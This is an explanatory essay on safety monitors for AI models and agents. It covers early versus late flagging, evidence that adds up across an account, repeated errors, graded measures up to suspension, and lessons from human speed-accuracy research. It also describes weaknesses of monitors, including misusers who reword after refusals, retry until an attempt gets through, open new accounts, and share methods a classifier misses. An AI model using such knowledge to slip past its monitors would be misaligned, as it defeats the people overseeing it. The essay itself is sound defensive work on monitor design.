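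The start of the window is uncertain. For the split-up tasks, a language model, Claude Opus 5, chose the message where each window starts. A model from another company labelled 40 of the same runs and chose the same message in 27. Half of the windows are ten messages or fewer, so a difference of a few messages matters.

The monitors also wrongly flag runs that end in a refusal. When the agent refused at the point where it would first have committed to harm, the monitor that judges its latest action had still flagged 47% of the runs, nearly five times the rate allowed for ordinary harmless traffic. The monitor that judges the tasks as a whole flagged 95%. It gave the refusal message an average score of 9.3 out of 10, apparently because a refusal that mentions fraud confirms that the user wanted fraud.

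Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. That is right if a flag stops the agent. But a flag added to the account's record may be correct evidence that the user is attempting something harmful, so the operator should store refused requests separately from harmful actions.

These results all come from synthetic runs in which no attacker adapted to the monitor. They are better evidence of which designs flag too early or too late than of how many real attacks a monitor would catch.

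### First alerts at low false-alarm rates

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, found a similar gap between ranking and timing in monitors that predict whether an agent will fail its task. These monitors look for failure rather than misuse, but they also have to decide before the run is finished. The researchers trained small neural networks on records of past runs, labelled only by whether each run succeeded. They limited false alarms to 10% of successful runs and recorded when the first alert came.

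The measure of ranking is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and, for random guessing, equals the share of prefixes that the monitor should flag. In this table, an alert counts as early if it comes more than three steps before the end.

| Type of task | Ranking score | Score from guessing | Failed runs with an early alert | Average share of the run left at the alert |
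|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 0.900 | 0.363 | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Dialogue with tools | 0.696 | 0.089 | 19.2% | 10.6% |
| Coding | 0.533 | 0.092 | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Command line | 0.557 | 0.070 | 17.8% | 21.5% |

(The last column counts failed runs without an alert as zero.)

The browsing monitor had the best ranking score but gave almost no early alerts. The score overstates its performance because browsing runs are short, so a large share of prefixes fall near the end of a failed run and even guessing scores 0.363. The monitor also missed 71% of failed runs. Raising the false-alarm limit to 20% increased its early alerts to only 0.8%, but nearly doubled the command-line monitor's, to 33.5%. With a 5% limit, the command-line monitor's early alerts fell to 7.9%.

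The alerts came late partly because Huang and colleagues trained the monitors to give high scores only from three steps before the end of a failed run, so an earlier alert counted as an error in training. In another version of the paper, with more browsing runs, they also tested monitors trained to give high scores throughout a failed run. For browsing, the average share of the run left at the first alert rose from 3.5% to 40.1%, while false alarms rose only from 7.4% to 9.1%. Developers who want early warnings should therefore train monitors to give them. Some of the gain may not carry over to new tasks, because every test task had also appeared in training and the monitor could have learned which tasks usually fail.

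Some failures can't be predicted from the visible steps. In about 71% of the failed coding runs, the failure appeared only when a final test checked the work. Similarly, a misuse monitor can't predict misuse from the record if the harmful purpose never appears there.

The browsing monitor's alerts were 97% correct, largely because 92% of the runs failed. If only 1 run in 1,000 failed, fewer than 1 alert in 250 would be correct at the same error rates.

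*HINTBench* (2026), which covers harmful agent behaviour that arises without an attacker, compares finished and unfinished runs. The best model had an average F1 of 80.3 out of 100 on complete runs. When the researchers cut unsafe runs off just after the first risky action, the best score was 64.4, and that model tended to call runs safe. The Oxford monitors instead tended to call split-up tasks unsafe, perhaps because their thresholds were set to use up a 10% false-alarm budget. Whether a monitor flags a run too late or too early seems to depend as much on its threshold as on how well it can tell safe runs from unsafe ones.

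### Evidence that adds up over an account

A single weak flag can become strong evidence if others follow it. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 misuses a service, and the classifier again flags 95% of harmful exchanges and 0.05% of harmless ones. As with single exchanges, one flag on a new account gives a probability of misuse of about 1.9%. Each flag multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.0005, or 1,900, if the errors are independent, so when the next exchange is flagged too, the odds are

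1,900 × 1,900 / 99,999 ≈ 36

which is a probability of about 97%. So an operator who would never suspend an account after one flag might have good reason to after two.

This calculation assumes that each account has had only two exchanges and that both of a misuser's exchanges are harmful. An active account has many more chances of a false flag, which is the same problem as repeated looks. With 500 harmless exchanges a month and independent errors, 2.6% of innocent accounts would get at least two flags. If a misuser hides two harmful exchanges among 498 harmless ones, an account with two or more flags that month has only about a 1 in 2,900 chance of being a misuser's. A rule such as "suspend after two flags" therefore needs a time limit or an exchange limit. The operator also has to measure the rule's false positives per account, as Gao's audit recommends for any measure that acts on accounts.

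Requiring five flags a month would reduce the share of innocent accounts affected to about 1 in 150,000. It would also miss everyone who needs fewer than five harmful exchanges, except the few whose harmless exchanges are wrongly flagged often enough to bring their total to five.

### When the same error repeats

The sum fails badly if one person's harmless questions keep triggering the same error. For example, a toxicologist may ask about lethal doses every day. If the classifier mistakes the first question for an attempt to poison someone, it will probably make the same mistake with the second, so the second flag adds almost no information.

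Suppose that out of a million accounts, 10 belong to misusers and 100 belong to toxicologists. The classifier wrongly flags every exchange the toxicologists have. For everyone else, it flags 0.04% of exchanges, so the overall false positive rate is still about 0.05%. The table shows how many accounts would have had every exchange flagged.

| Exchanges so far, all flagged | Misusers | Toxicologists | Other innocent users | Probability of misuse |
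|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 100 | 400 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 9.0 | 100 | 0.2 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 6.0 | 100 | 0 | 5.6% |

Few of the other innocent users get a second flag, but the toxicologists do. After two flags, the probability of misuse is therefore 8.3% instead of 97%. Further flags lower it slightly, because the classifier always flags the toxicologists but occasionally misses a misuser. An operator who suspended accounts after two flags would suspend 100 toxicologists along with nine misusers.

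Solving the problem requires a different kind of evidence, not more of the same. Suppose a second check assesses what the person is trying to do instead of the subject, and that it correctly identifies 90% of misusers but wrongly identifies 5% of toxicologists as misusers. Applied to the accounts with two flags, it leaves about eight misusers and five toxicologists, so the probability of misuse rises to 62%. The check could be a human review or proof that the user works in toxicology, although a misuser might have that proof too.

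An operator can find out how much evidence a repeated flag adds by sampling accounts that reviewers have cleared and measuring how often a flagged account gets another flag. In this example, about 1 in 5 innocent flagged accounts would get a second flag on the next exchange, compared with 1 in 2,000 if errors were independent. The operator should use the measured rate for the second flag and, if possible, measure it separately for each subject.

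Connecting accounts raises the same issue. Two flagged accounts that share a payment card may belong to one person, in which case their flags belong in one record. Two accounts that share a university's network could belong to colleagues in the same chemistry department, and their flags could have the same innocent cause.

### From closer watching to suspension

The operator doesn't have to choose between ignoring an account and suspending it. OpenAI's manual reviews, for example, can also end in restrictions. Milder measures make sense on weaker evidence because they cost an innocent user less. By the same cost rule as for a single answer, moving to a stronger measure is worthwhile when

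p × (extra harm prevented) > (1 − p) × (extra cost to an innocent user)

where p is the probability that the account is misusing the service. The table gives assumed values in units of one wrongful stop, for an account that would do as much harm as 1,000 wrongful stops if nobody intervened. Each measure except suspension includes closer watching.

| Measure | Cost to an innocent user | Harm prevented if the account is misusing the service | Worthwhile above |
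|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watching, with a slower check on every exchange | 0.01 | 500 | 0.002% |
| A warning | 0.5 | 550 | 1.0% |
| Limits on the subject or on agent use | 10 | 800 | 3.7% |
| Suspension | 200 | 950 | 56% |

With these values, one flag on a new account (1.9%) justifies a warning. Two flags justify limits if the operator allows for toxicologists (8.3%). If the operator wrongly assumes that errors are independent, two flags seem to justify suspension (97%). Limits on the subject would still block questions that toxicologists need to ask.

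A warning tells a real misuser that the operator has noticed. Some will stop, but others will open a new account and start again with a clean record. Closer watching doesn't alert the misuser as long as the slower check causes no noticeable delay, and it also collects evidence needed for the next decision.

The cut-offs depend heavily on the assumed harm. If the misuse were 100 times as bad, suspension would be worthwhile above a 1.3% probability of misuse, so a single flag would be enough. In the million accounts above, that would mean suspending about 500 innocent users after their first exchange to stop nine or ten misusers. Pausing each flagged account until someone has read the conversation would prevent most of the same harm and disrupt the innocent users much less, provided the review takes hours and not weeks.

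## How people decide when to stop, and how classifiers differ

A person who reviews a flagged account also has to decide when to stop reading. Psychologists have measured how people trade speed for accuracy since the late nineteenth century, and their leading model is a continuous version of Wald's test. Some of their findings apply here, mostly to human reviewers and to slower models that give a verdict either way, but others would mislead an operator who applied them to a streaming classifier.

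### The drift diffusion model

In a common experiment, a person watches dots on a screen. Some move together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and the person presses one of two keys to report the direction. Looking for longer helps because a single glimpse is unreliable.

The drift diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff set out in a 1978 paper on memory, describes such a decision as a running total x, the evidence for one answer minus the evidence for the other. The total starts at zero and changes in each short interval dt by

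dx = A dt + c dW

A is the drift, the average rate at which evidence for the correct answer builds up. The term c dW is random noise, and c sets its size. The person answers when the total reaches +z or −z. If +z is the correct answer, the drift usually carries the total there, but noise sometimes takes it to −z first.

Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the error rate and the average decision time:

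error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az / c²))

decision time = (z / A) × tanh(Az / c²)

As its argument grows, tanh rises from 0 towards 1. When the boundary is high, decision time therefore grows roughly in proportion to z, while errors fall exponentially.

Modellers usually represent an instruction to hurry or take care as a change in the boundary, z. With A and c both equal to 1, a boundary of 2 gives an error rate of 1.8% and an average decision time of 1.93 units. A boundary of 0.5 gives an error rate of 27% and an average decision time of 0.23 units. The person who hurries decides eight times as fast and makes 15 times as many errors, although the dots are no harder to see.

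The brain may get the same effect without moving a boundary. *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP* reports on monkeys that switched between fast and careful choices. Just before a choice, neurons in an area involved in eye movements reached the same firing rate in both cases. The starting level changed, and so did an extra signal that grew with time and pushed the activity closer to the fixed level. An operator can likewise lower the threshold by 1 or add 1 to every logit, with the same effect.

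The link to Wald's test appears when the error formula is rearranged:

ln[(1 − error rate) / error rate] = 2Az / c²

The left side is the logarithm of Wald's upper boundary when both kinds of error are equally common, so the right side is the person's boundary in nats. In the example, a boundary of 1 equals 2 nats. The classifier that gained an average of 0.2 nats per harmful token would need about 34 tokens to reach error rates of 0.1% in both directions, almost exactly as many as the one-sided test needed. Wald and Wolfowitz's proof also applies here, so no other rule with the same accuracy is faster on average, provided the drift and noise stay constant.

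The model reproduces several features of real choices, including the long tail of slow answers, but a good fit doesn't prove that people add up evidence. *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* shows that an accumulation model can fit data from strategies that don't add up evidence at all. For example, someone might wait for one striking piece of evidence and answer on that alone. A classifier that blocks an output on a single high score works in much the same way.

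### Correct answers per unit of time

The model doesn't determine where the boundary should be. One proposal is that people choose the boundary that maximises their reward rate, the number of correct answers per unit of time:

reward rate = (1 − error rate) / (decision time + T)

T is the rest of the time from one decision to the next, including the time to see the picture, press the key and wait for the next picture. In the table, drift and noise are both 1 and T is 5.

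| Boundary | Wrong answers | Decision time | Correct answers per time unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 0.23 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 | 0.153 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 | 0.142 |

The careful person is right nearly every time but completes fewer trials. The hasty person saves half a time unit per trial compared with the boundary of 1, a small saving when each trial takes at least 5 units.

According to Bogacz and colleagues' analysis, the best boundary satisfies

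exp(2Az / c²) = 1 + 2(A / c)² × (T − z / A)

In the example, this gives a best boundary of 1.09 and an error rate of 10%. If T falls to 2, the best boundary drops to 0.65 and the error rate rises to 21%, because a wasted trial matters less. If T rises to 20, the best boundary rises to 1.81 and the error rate falls to 2.6%. When the picture contains no information, the best policy is to guess immediately.

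Setting the boundary too high loses less reward than setting it too low by the same amount. With a T of 5, a boundary 0.5 above the best one loses 3% of the reward, while one 0.5 below loses 6%. Someone who isn't sure where the best boundary lies should therefore lean towards a higher one.

### What people do when paid by the answer

In *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010) tested these predictions on 80 adults in two experiments. They paid one cent for each correct answer and gave $100 to the highest earner in each group of 20. Each block of trials lasted a fixed time, so people who answered slowly saw fewer trials. In three kinds of block, the pause before the next trial was 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds. In a fourth, it was 0.5 seconds after a correct answer and 2 seconds after a wrong one.

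In seven-minute blocks, twenty people judged the direction of moving dots, 11% of which moved together. The other 60 looked at a grid of 100 squares and judged whether more or fewer than half contained a star. The grid had 40 or 60 stars in easy blocks and 47 or 53 in hard ones, and each block lasted four minutes.

When the pauses between trials were longer, people took more time and made fewer errors, as the theory predicts. But on average they set their boundaries too high. In the star experiment, the excess was statistically significant in seven of the eight combinations of pause and difficulty. Some of the lowest earners across the two experiments spent about ten times as long on each decision as other participants.

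Among the top-earning half of the star group, the excess was significant in only one of the eight combinations. The researchers conclude that a substantial subset of people choose the boundary that maximises reward. Selecting high earners weakens this evidence, because people whose boundaries happen to be near the best one earn more and so are more likely to be selected. A real excess is also harder to detect in a smaller group. The tendency to be too careful doesn't depend on selecting high earners.

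People may be too careful because they value being right for its own sake, or because they can't judge the timing precisely and waiting too long does less harm than deciding too soon. Practice also seems to matter. The review *Of monkeys and men* notes that some people favour accuracy over reward, at least until they know the task well. In other settings, people come closer to the best trade-off. Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues reanalysed data from a task that combined several senses and found reward rates close to the maximum (*Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, 2015).

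A few of the first 20 people in the star experiment simply held one key down, so they answered instantly and were wrong about half the time. With a half-second pause between trials, this gives one correct answer a second, as many as someone who takes half a second over each grid and never makes a mistake. The researchers then required everyone to release the keys between trials. Paying reviewers by the number of correct verdicts is likely to encourage a similar shortcut. If under 2% of flagged exchanges are harmful, a reviewer who clears every case unread is right more than 98% of the time.

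### Whether the boundary falls during a decision

So far the boundary has stayed the same throughout a decision. Several theorists, including Jan Drugowitsch and colleagues in 2012, have argued that lowering the boundary over time brings more reward under various conditions. If some trials show clear motion and others almost none, a person who is still undecided after several seconds is probably looking at a trial with almost none. Looking longer will then add little evidence, so it is better to answer on weak evidence and move on. Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016) find in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making* that the best boundaries also fall when people choose between options of different value.

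Researchers disagree about whether people lower their decision boundary over time. *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (2015) notes that the fixed-boundary model had been tested in dozens of kinds of task without systematic misfit. When researchers fit both kinds of model to the same response times, fixed boundaries generally describe people better, although some experiments with monkeys show signs of urgency. *Differences in Evidence Representations Give Rise to the Illusion*, a preprint, argues that the pattern usually taken as proof of a falling boundary depends on the assumption that people decide on the balance of evidence between the options.

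Falling boundaries are better supported when there is a deadline, with people accepting weaker evidence as it approaches. *Of monkeys and men* notes that without a deadline, the extra reward from a falling boundary might be small. People would then have little reason to learn to use a falling boundary, and experimenters would find it hard to detect.

### Targets that rarely appear

People are too careful when both answers are equally common, but when one answer is rare, they tend to miss it. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed the second effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

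Trained searchers still miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those rates reflect how hard the targets are to see as well as how rare they are.

Part of the effect comes from trying to make as few mistakes as possible. Someone with that aim should require a likelihood ratio 99 times as high before reporting a target if targets appear in 1% of images instead of half. Always reporting "nothing there" would then be right 99% of the time. By the cost rule, that policy is bad only because missing a weapon is much worse than opening a harmless bag.

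But people also miss rare targets because they search less thoroughly. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes a common explanation, that people who expect to find nothing give up sooner, so they often never look at the target. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* instead attributes the misses to how strongly an item must stand out before the searcher responds. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials and attribute most missed rare targets to lapses of attention.

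These findings apply fairly directly to reviewers who make a second check. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged about 5,095 exchanges a day, of which 95 were harmful, a prevalence of 1.9%. If reviewers missed 30% of the harmful ones, they would clear about 28 a day, compared with seven at a miss rate of 7%. Reading text differs from searching an image, so the real numbers could be quite different, but there is no obvious reason why boredom or low expectations would not affect people reviewing text.

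Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped, which was to insert bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right. It also increased false alarms. An operator could copy this by giving reviewers short practice sets during each shift, in which half the items are harmful. Scattering test cases through the normal queue is less promising, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

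An automated classifier applies the same calculation to every answer. With a fixed threshold, its miss rate therefore doesn't depend on how rare harm is, as long as the harmful text stays the same. But rarity can still affect the miss rate through the people who set the threshold. When almost every stop is a false alarm, an operator has a strong incentive to lower the limit on false alarms. In the earlier example of a probe, lowering that limit from 5.5% of harmless exchanges to 0.05% raised the miss rate from 8% to 61%, a larger increase than the one in Wolfe's experiment. A cascade can also miss harm in the way that the study of moving displays suggests, because the slower classifier never inspects a harmful exchange that doesn't stand out enough for the probe to escalate it.

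### Looking again at the same text

The stars in Bogacz and colleagues' experiment didn't move, yet people who looked for longer made fewer errors. In the drift diffusion model, the reason is noise inside the observer. Each look at the same grid gives a slightly different impression, and averaging the impressions removes some of the noise.

Most streaming classifiers have no such noise to remove. They give the same text the same score every time, so rereading it adds no evidence. Looking longer, which makes people more accurate, helps these classifiers only if they wait for more tokens, and those tokens may be harmful.

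A slower monitor that writes out its reasoning is more like a person. It may reach different verdicts on the same text, so repeating the check can help. Suppose it always misjudges 5% of texts and has a 10% chance of misjudging each of the others on each run. One run gives an error rate of 14.5%. Taking the majority verdict of five runs lowers it to 5.8%, but even 100 runs can't bring it below 5%.

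People's error rates have a similar floor. An extended version of the drift diffusion model lets the drift vary from trial to trial around a positive average. In some trials the drift is negative, so the evidence points to the wrong answer and looking for longer only makes the person more certain of it. If the drift follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation is half its average, 2.3% of answers will be wrong however high the boundary is set. If the standard deviation equals the average, the floor is 16%. This finding transfers well to classifiers, where negative drift means harmful text that resembles harmless text, because neither a higher threshold nor a longer wait helps in those cases.

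Some models of human choice include a leak, so that old evidence fades. A moving average of a classifier's scores does the same. A leak reduces accuracy in experiments where the right answer never changes during a trial. With a drift and noise of 1, and a leak that removes the accumulated evidence at a rate of 1 per time unit, someone made to answer after watching for a very long time would still be wrong 8% of the time, while perfect accumulation would bring the errors close to zero. But in a streamed answer, harm can begin partway through, so it helps to forget a long harmless opening, for the same reason that the CUSUM does better than a one-sided test.

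### Two answers or one

In the dots experiment, "left" and "right" both end the trial. A streaming classifier can stop early only to block, because it can't safely clear an answer before the end. The formulas for human errors and decision times assume two boundaries, so they don't apply to harmless answers. An operator who used them to estimate the false positive rate would wrongly expect it to stay the same for long answers.

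The analogy fits much better when the material to be judged is already complete. A tool call waiting to run, an escalated exchange held for a slower check and a flagged account can each get one of two verdicts. Suppose a reviewer reads an account's past conversations one at a time, and each adds an average of 0.5 nats of evidence for the right verdict. If misuse and innocence are equally likely at the start, the reviewer needs an average of 5.3 conversations to reach an error rate of 5% and about nine to reach 1%, so cutting errors to a fifth requires only 70% more reading.

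But most flagged accounts don't start at even odds. After one flag on a new account, the probability of misuse was 1.9%. A reviewer who accepts a 5% chance of being wrong could clear that account without reading anything. To make reading worthwhile, the operator has to set a stricter limit for clearing accounts, based on how bad it would be to miss a misuser. This problem doesn't show up in the typical laboratory task, because the two answers are equally likely and the two errors are equally bad.

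### What a delay costs

When someone is trying to maximise their reward rate, an extra second of thought lowers that rate by the same amount whatever the right answer is, because it always postpones the next trial. A streaming classifier can keep reading without postponing anything, since the service can check many answers at once. Its delay matters only if the answer is harmful.

This changes the best policy most when the evidence is poor. A person who learns nothing from the dots should guess immediately and move to the next trial. If a classifier's scores are uninformative, guessing at random would block a large share of harmless answers for no benefit. The service should instead follow the cost rule and let everything through when harm is rare enough, or block everything when a miss is bad enough. The reward-maximising boundary therefore doesn't apply to a streaming classifier, and neither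 does the advice to hurry when the next case is already waiting.

Another measure from the same research fits better. Bayes risk is a weighted sum of decision time and errors:

Bayes risk = c₁ × (decision time) + c₂ × (error rate)

Here c₁ is the cost of a unit of time and c₂ the cost of an error. The formula has the same form as the total cost used for early classification of time series. In an experiment by Jerome Busemeyer and Amnon Rapoport, cited in Bogacz and colleagues' 2006 analysis, people chose boundaries close to those that minimise the formula's value. People can therefore adapt to stated costs for time and errors, at least in a simple task. For a classifier, both costs still have to depend on whether the answer is harmful.

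When a service holds text back, each extra second of delay adds the same loss, because every user waits, whether or not the answer is harmful. This is also true of the time human reviewers spend, because they can read only one case at a time. If opening a case and finding the relevant context takes a long time, reward-rate theory suggests reading more carefully once the case is open, just as the best boundary rose from 0.65 to 1.81 when the time between decisions rose from 2 to 20. That advice seems sound as long as the operator doesn't count missing weapons content and wrongly flagging a chemist as equal errors.

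### Who moves the boundary

A person's boundary can change without any instruction, whereas a classifier's threshold changes only when the operator changes it. People tend to slow down after a mistake and speed up with practice, and a tired reviewer may settle for less evidence. In Drugowitsch and colleagues' analysis, the trade-off between speed and accuracy could change from one trial to the next.

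A fixed threshold helps anyone who has to guarantee a false positive rate. Testing the 5,990 harmless answers needed to certify a budget of 0.05% would be of little use if the threshold were different by the end of the week. But a fixed threshold can't respond when the traffic changes. The operator may also bring back human habits by lowering the threshold after a publicised failure and raising it again after complaints. Recording the reason for each change can help operators avoid setting the threshold in reaction to the latest mistake.

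A person's boundary may fall during a decision because someone who is still undecided after a long look is probably facing a hard trial. In a chat answer, similar reasoning mostly counts against lowering a classifier's threshold, because a long answer that has raised no alarm is usually harmless. A falling threshold would also produce more false alarms as the number of checks grew. By the cost rule, the threshold should rise once much of the harm has already happened.

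Tool calls are different because they have something like a deadline. In the earlier example, the cut-off was 4.5% while the model was still writing the call. Once the call is complete, there is no more text to wait for, so the cut-off drops to 0.1%, the cut-off for a single look. This falling boundary resembles what people do when time is running out. An operator could use a high threshold during the call and a much lower one just before the software runs it.

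### Stimuli that fight back

A misuser can change the wording after each refusal, unlike the dots in an experiment, which don't adapt to the person watching them. Changing the wording in this way amounts to lowering the drift. With the boundary and noise both set to 1, halving the drift from 1 to 0.5 raises the error rate from 12% to 27%, while the average decision time rises only from 0.76 to 0.92. A person making the decisions would hardly notice that anything had changed. A classifier's response times are even less informative, so an operator can't rely on slow decisions as a warning that the material has become harder.

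Retrying helps a misuser even if they learn nothing from each attempt. If a classifier catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 14 times has a 51% chance of getting at least one past it. A catch rate from a test in which each attacker tries only once overstates the protection against someone who keeps trying. A human reviewer's miss rate measured in a laboratory would mislead in the same way. But retrying also leaves evidence, since those 14 attempts would usually put 13 or 14 flags on one account, unless the person opens a new account each time.

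The biggest difference between classifiers and people is that when a service uses one classifier for every decision, one error can repeat across every user. The people in Bogacz and colleagues' experiments differed widely: some earned nearly as much as possible, while a few took ten times as long as the rest. A group of reviewers will also differ, so an attack that gets past one may not get past the next.

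Suppose 1,000 people each try the same attack method once. If reviewers miss 5% of such attempts independently, about 50 succeed. A classifier that always misses 5% of attack methods and catches the rest has the same average miss rate, but for any one method, either all 1,000 attempts succeed or none do. People who find a method that works can also tell others, so attempts will concentrate on the methods the classifier misses. Similarly, if the classifier misunderstands harmless content about toxicology, the error affects every toxicologist who uses the service.

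Human errors aren't fully independent either. Reviewers who have had the same training and see the same long run of harmless cases tend to miss the same things. A second opinion, from a person or a program, helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. A second copy of the same classifier adds nothing, but Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier can catch some of each other's misses. One benefit of shared errors is that when an operator corrects a classifier's mistake, the correction applies to every user immediately, whereas each reviewer has to learn it separately and may forget it.
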